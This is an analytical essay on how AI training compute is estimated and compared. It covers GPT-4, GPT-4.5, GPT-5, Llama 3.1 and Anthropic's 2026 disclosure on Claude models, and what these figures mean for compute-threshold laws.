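A researcher can leave a model out of a trend and then check the trend against it. Epoch AI made a similar check by starting from GPT-3, the largest model of early 2020, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year predicts 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. The same growth rates predict 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, which Epoch estimates at 5 × 10^25.

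This was not a true out-of-sample test, because the data used to make the prediction included the result. Epoch had estimated the growth rates of 4 to 5 times a year from 333 models released up to May 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 alone would have had little influence on the estimates, but the sample also included many other models from the years being predicted.

Epoch therefore repeated the exercise with only the models released before GPT-3. Compute for notable models had grown 3.2 times a year, and for frontier models 6.9 times. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give a much wider range for GPT-4:

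3.1 × 10^23 × 3.2^2.8 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

3.1 × 10^23 × 6.9^2.8 = 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate for GPT-4 is inside this range, as is nearly all of its 90% interval (8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP). The check would have detected a tenfold error in the trend's prediction but not a twofold one. Epoch also chose its definition of frontier models after GPT-4's release, so the check was not completely blind.

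Kumar and Manning similarly checked their forecast of how many models would pass each compute threshold. Every actual count for 2020 to 2023 was within their 90% intervals, which they call "considerable evidence" for the forecast, but this is not surprising because they had fitted the forecast to data from 2017 to 2023. Their figure for the end of 2024 is better evidence, because they left that year's data out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24. Even this test was not fully independent, since they had set the size of that year's largest model to match Epoch's figure for GPT-4o.

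### Choosing exclusions to suit a result

Exclusions also let researchers choose the answer they prefer, even without meaning to. Keeping AlphaGo in the kinked trend gives growth of 3.3 times a year, and leaving it out gives 4.2. There are respectable reasons for either choice, so someone who expects compute growth to slow could keep AlphaGo in, and someone who expects it to continue could leave it out.

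The best protection is to publish the trend with and without the excluded model, as Epoch AI did for AlphaGo. Epoch also tried different definitions of a frontier model. Counting anywhere from the top five to the top 20 models gave growth of 5.2 to 5.4 times a year from 2010 to 2024, while an older definition, based on how far a model was above the average for its time, gave 3.7. The definition therefore mattered more over that period than excluding AlphaGo, which left the single-line trend at 5.3.

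It also helps to have a reason for leaving a model out that doesn't depend on the result. When Kumar and Manning estimated how much of each year's training compute went to the largest model, they excluded the 2018 value of 78% as an outlier, since the other values were between 10% and 50%. They had only a few years of data and gave no reason to think that 2018 was a different kind of year. The exclusion probably had little effect on their forecast, because the forecast is much more sensitive to low shares than to high ones.

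*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* handled a similar case differently. To measure progress in training methods, the paper first estimated how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, using three families of Llama models. The first two families imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by factors of 5 and 4 a year, respectively, but Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so they kept it and also published each family's result separately. Their combined estimate was a factor of 6 a year, and leaving out Llama 3.1 would have reduced it to between 4 and 5.

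## Comparing later models with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1

People often describe a new model or data center as some multiple of GPT-4. If the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, a model that is "ten times GPT-4" took about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in its final training run. Using Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, such a model's compute could range from 8.2 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The multiple applies only to the number of operations. A developer who follows the compute-optimal rule would use ten times the compute to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as many tokens. Chip-hours also grow by less than the multiple if the larger run uses faster chips. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 3.2 times that of an A100, the chip reportedly used to train GPT-4, so at the same utilization a run on H100s with ten times the compute takes about three times the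 chip-hours.

### Measuring data centers in GPT-4s

In December 2025, Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, or one about every 32 hours. The site could complete around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data center to more than double this rate by the end of 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to complete over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours.

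These numbers assume 16-bit arithmetic, to match GPT-4's training. In NVIDIA's tests, Llama 3.1 405B trained 1.6 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. With that speedup, the same chips could complete about 37 runs a month instead of 23.

Capacity sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run. A single run with 70 times GPT-4's training compute would use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times Epoch's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. Companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

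### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the model people are most likely to mean when they talk about ten times GPT-4's training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI has historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, so half a generation would be tenfold. But Epoch also thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5, and a full generation would have meant 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The name is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

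Cost is a better guide. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. For GPT-4.5, the article uses $200 million for pretraining in a worked example, but a note to the same sentence gives an expected cost close to but slightly below Grok 4's. At Grok 4's FLOP per dollar, these costs correspond to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and just under 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

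The hardware method gives a similar range, but its inputs are assumptions. At 35% utilization, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 running for 165 days would perform 4.9 × 10^26.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a GPT generation | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 | 5.5 |
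| $200 million at Grok 4's price | 2 × 10^26 | 10 | 5 |
| Just under $500 million at Grok 4's price | up to 5 × 10^26 | up to 24 | up to 13 |
| 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5 | 3 |
| 100,000 H100s for 165 days | 4.9 × 10^26 | 23 | 13 |
| Figure used by Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | 190 | 105 |

The last figure is almost certainly too high. At Grok 4's price it would have cost $4 billion, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent only about $5 billion on all its research and development compute in 2024. That rough total combines $3 billion for training models with $2 billion for research chips. Epoch got the $2 billion by doubling a reported $1 billion of amortization.

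Without that figure, the estimates still differ by almost a factor of five. Even if GPT-4's compute were known exactly, GPT-4.5 could have used from five to 24 times as much.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 broke the pattern of each GPT model using more compute than the last. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final training run very likely took more compute than GPT-5's. It attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

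Developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pretraining, with the same spending on post-training. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate because the data were limited and the savings vary with the benchmark.

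OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch suggests that this would have taken too long. Post-training needs specially designed tasks and data, as well as many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered.

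Epoch's article gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, but we can infer a rough range from it. At Grok 4's price, the $22 million in the example buys 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as GPT-4. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, so it probably took more than that. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models took less than three times its compute, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was typical, it took between one and three times GPT-4's compute.

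Even someone who knew GPT-5's pretraining compute would have to guess how much reinforcement learning added. If pretraining took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if reinforcement learning added 10%, and 9 × 10^25 FLOP if it took twice as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would catch up in eight months. After that, scaling it further would take as much additional compute as scaling pretraining by the same factor. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

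OpenAI's loss figures are consistent with that prediction. They fall from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026. More compute and better algorithms would both lower the loss, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Anthropic's statement about Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study behind the 6ND rule, gave the company's first official indication of how much compute its recent models took. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models in response to a similar release by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

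On the same day, McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Claude, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. This account comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the same claim to Kaplan's post.

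That ceiling is 4.8 times the usual estimate for GPT-4 and 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The statement leaves several things open:

| Question | What Anthropic's staff have said |
|---|---|
| Which models? | "Most" of those released in 2026, without naming them |
| Do they include leading models? | Yes, some that advanced the frontier |
| Do they include unreleased models? | No |
| Which training stages count? | Pretraining and post-training, including reinforcement learning |
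| Does the compute of a larger "teacher" model count? | Not stated |

The answer about training stages is secondhand. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that a reply on X had confirmed it.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, which could be Anthropic's strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed compute estimates on the forum, argued that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could all have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The models below that threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. 机器之心 read the statement more broadly, taking it to mean that Anthropic's main record-setting models fall below the threshold. The wording allows either reading, though under Nesov's, the frontier models McCandlish meant would have to be older Opus versions.

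The statement also doesn't cover Anthropic's best model. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model.

### Outside estimates of the newest models

McCandlish's statement led Nesov to lower an estimate. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which the 6ND rule turns into the same total:

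6 × 650 × 10^9 × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov now considers 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely:

6 × 450 × 10^9 × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The revision also assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 25,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a run would take 85 days, compared with 88 days for the original. The fourfold drop therefore comes from halving both the number of chips and their speed.

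Both versions are internally consistent, as the leaked figures for GPT-4 were. Nesov had partly chosen the first set of inputs to give believable profit margins at Anthropic's prices. The new set also gives believable margins, but it assumes that the company runs its chips less efficiently. An outside estimate can therefore fit everything the public knows about a model and still be too high by a factor of four.

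An estimate for Mythos is higher still. A calculation on the LessWrong page of *My picture of the present in AI* starts from the power available to each leading company in late 2025, about 1 to 2 gigawatts for all purposes. It assigns 300 megawatts to one training run, which is enough for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either cluster has a peak of about 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilization then gives

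4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The calculation gives about 10^27 FLOP as a reasonable estimate for Mythos and for another model, nicknamed Spud. This could be right if Mythos is one of the exceptions to McCandlish's "most"; otherwise it is at least ten times too high. The same cluster would need about a week to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much of its hardware Anthropic used for one model, and for how long.

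| Model | Basis | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 series | Nesov's first guess | 3 × 10^26 (8-bit) | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 series | Nesov's revised inputs | 7 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Most 2026 Claude models | McCandlish's statement | under 10^26 | under 4.8 | under 2.6 |
| Mythos and Spud | Power and chips | about 10^27 (8-bit) | 48 | 26 |
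| Anthropic's next large model | Nesov's forecast | 1.5 × 10^27 | 71 | 39 |

The last row is for a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

Continued pretraining makes these figures harder to interpret. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both extend the pretraining of existing models instead of always starting from scratch, and that Fable 5.2 is probably Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, a figure for Fable 5.2 could count all of its training or only the part added since Fable 5.0. McCandlish doesn't specify which.

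### Reinforcement learning

Kaplan wrote that because algorithms have improved so quickly, total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's capability than pretraining loss. But loss is also an incomplete guide, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the loss for several models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

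| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own text, so their models' losses aren't comparable. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup but tested OpenAI's models in their public setup.

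GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a better base model than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Epoch lists o3 among the models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it used more than three times as much as o3.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores would therefore put these two models in the wrong order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by placing models on a single capability scale without assuming any link to training compute, so researchers can compare scores with compute afterwards.

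### Better algorithms

A second reason that equal compute doesn't buy equal capability is that newer training methods need less of it. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, the combined estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. A model trained four years later with 10^26 FLOP would be equal to one trained by 2022 methods with

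10^26 × 6^4 = 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP

or about 6,200 times GPT-4's compute instead of 4.8 times. If the requirement fell only fourfold a year, the result would be about 1,200 times.

Numbers like these are a reason to be careful with raw ratios. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, mixture-of-experts designs make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A single yearly factor therefore can't convert every model's compute into GPT-4 equivalents, because the right factor depends on the size of the run.

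Opinions differ on how much of recent progress comes from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses perhaps 60 to 80%, which would leave at most 40% for compute and spending on data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, as saying that compute efficiency seems to be a "very large component" of the recent acceleration in AI research.

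The April 2026 model Mythos Preview shows why it is hard to measure how much of a model's improvement comes from research and how much from training compute. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to research by its human staff, but kept the details private and shared more only with outside reviewers. The same analysis gives increased training compute as another likely cause. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the compute figures for Mythos Preview and its predecessor.

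### Compute outside the final run

Some of the computation behind a model happens in other training runs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These can use a lot of compute that the usual total leaves out.

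If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model to imitate another that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the new model's training compute is 2.4 times GPT-4's, or 26 times if the teacher's compute is included. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have improved partly through distillation from the pretrained version of Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP while depending on a run that used well over that amount.

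Experiments are a much larger omission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-4.5's final run, estimated at $200 to $500 million, would equal 4 to 10% of the 2024 total. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

Kaplan made a similar point about Anthropic. A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, but compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A small company with enough chips for one such run would lack the research that made the run effective. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute and plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor the figures, which would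 help outsiders see how much compute is used outside a single large run.

### Consequences for compute thresholds

McCandlish's statement raises a problem for laws that use compute to identify the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are apparently below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

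It also affects proposals for international agreements. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, under which developers would publish new algorithms. The plan's designers considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit the algorithms. If frontier models need less compute than the designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

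Nesov thinks the conclusion depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the newest methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, or about four months on 25,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Matching Fable 5.2 would take longer. Compute could still limit who can build such a model, but the limit would have to fall as methods improve.

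### Which comparisons still work

Compute ratios are still useful for estimating how long a run would take on a given cluster or how much it would cost. They also help explain differences in capability between models that share a design and training method. Llama 3.1 405B took six times as much compute as the 70B version, which is a good explanation for its higher scores. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 70-fold, too large to be explained by any plausible estimation error. The compute ratio between GPT-4 and a 2026 reasoning model is much less informative, because compute may be the smallest difference between them.

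The reliability of a ratio also depends on both of its parts. If their errors are independent, the combined error comes from squaring the logarithm of each error factor, adding the squares and taking the square root. For GPT-4, the 90% interval is about a factor of 2.3 in each direction. Here is what an estimate of "ten times" could then mean:

| Uncertainty in the later model's compute | Range if the unit is GPT-4 | Range if the unit is Llama 3.1 405B |
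|---|---|---|
| None | 4–23 times | about 10 times |
| Factor of 2 | 3–30 times | 5–20 times |
| Factor of 5, as for some imputed estimates | 1.6–61 times | 2–50 times |

Using Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4 as the reference point makes a comparison much more precise when the later model's compute is well known. It helps very little for most closed models, because their compute is more uncertain than GPT-4's.

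A developer's own comparison of two models' training compute can be more accurate than outside estimates of either model's FLOP. If OpenAI reported that one of its models took ten times GPT-4's compute, that ratio could be exact even if outsiders disagreed about both totals.

### Whether Llama 3.1 is the better yardstick

Llama 3.1 405B is clearly a better reference point for training compute than GPT-4, because anyone can recalculate its total from Meta's published figures to within about 8%. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 is so wide that we can't be sure which model took more compute. By the usual estimates, Llama took 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, but the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.6.

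For example, the ceiling on training compute for most 2026 Claude models is 2.6 times Llama 3.1's compute, within a few percent, but it could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12 times GPT-4's.

Llama 3.1 is also more useful for measuring capability over time, because Meta released its weights. Researchers can run it on a benchmark written in 2026, while they can test the original GPT-4 only if OpenAI continues to offer it.

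Llama 3.1's main weakness as a reference point is that it is a dense model trained with little of the reinforcement learning that later models receive. A modern mixture-of-experts model would probably outperform it with the same compute, so "2.6 times Llama" is as poor a guide to capability as "4.8 times GPT-4". GPT-4 is also the more natural historical reference, since OpenAI released it 16 months earlier and many people remember what it could do. A writer who wants that association can give the FLOP figure first and the multiple of GPT-4 second, so that readers can recalculate the multiple if the estimate for GPT-4 changes.
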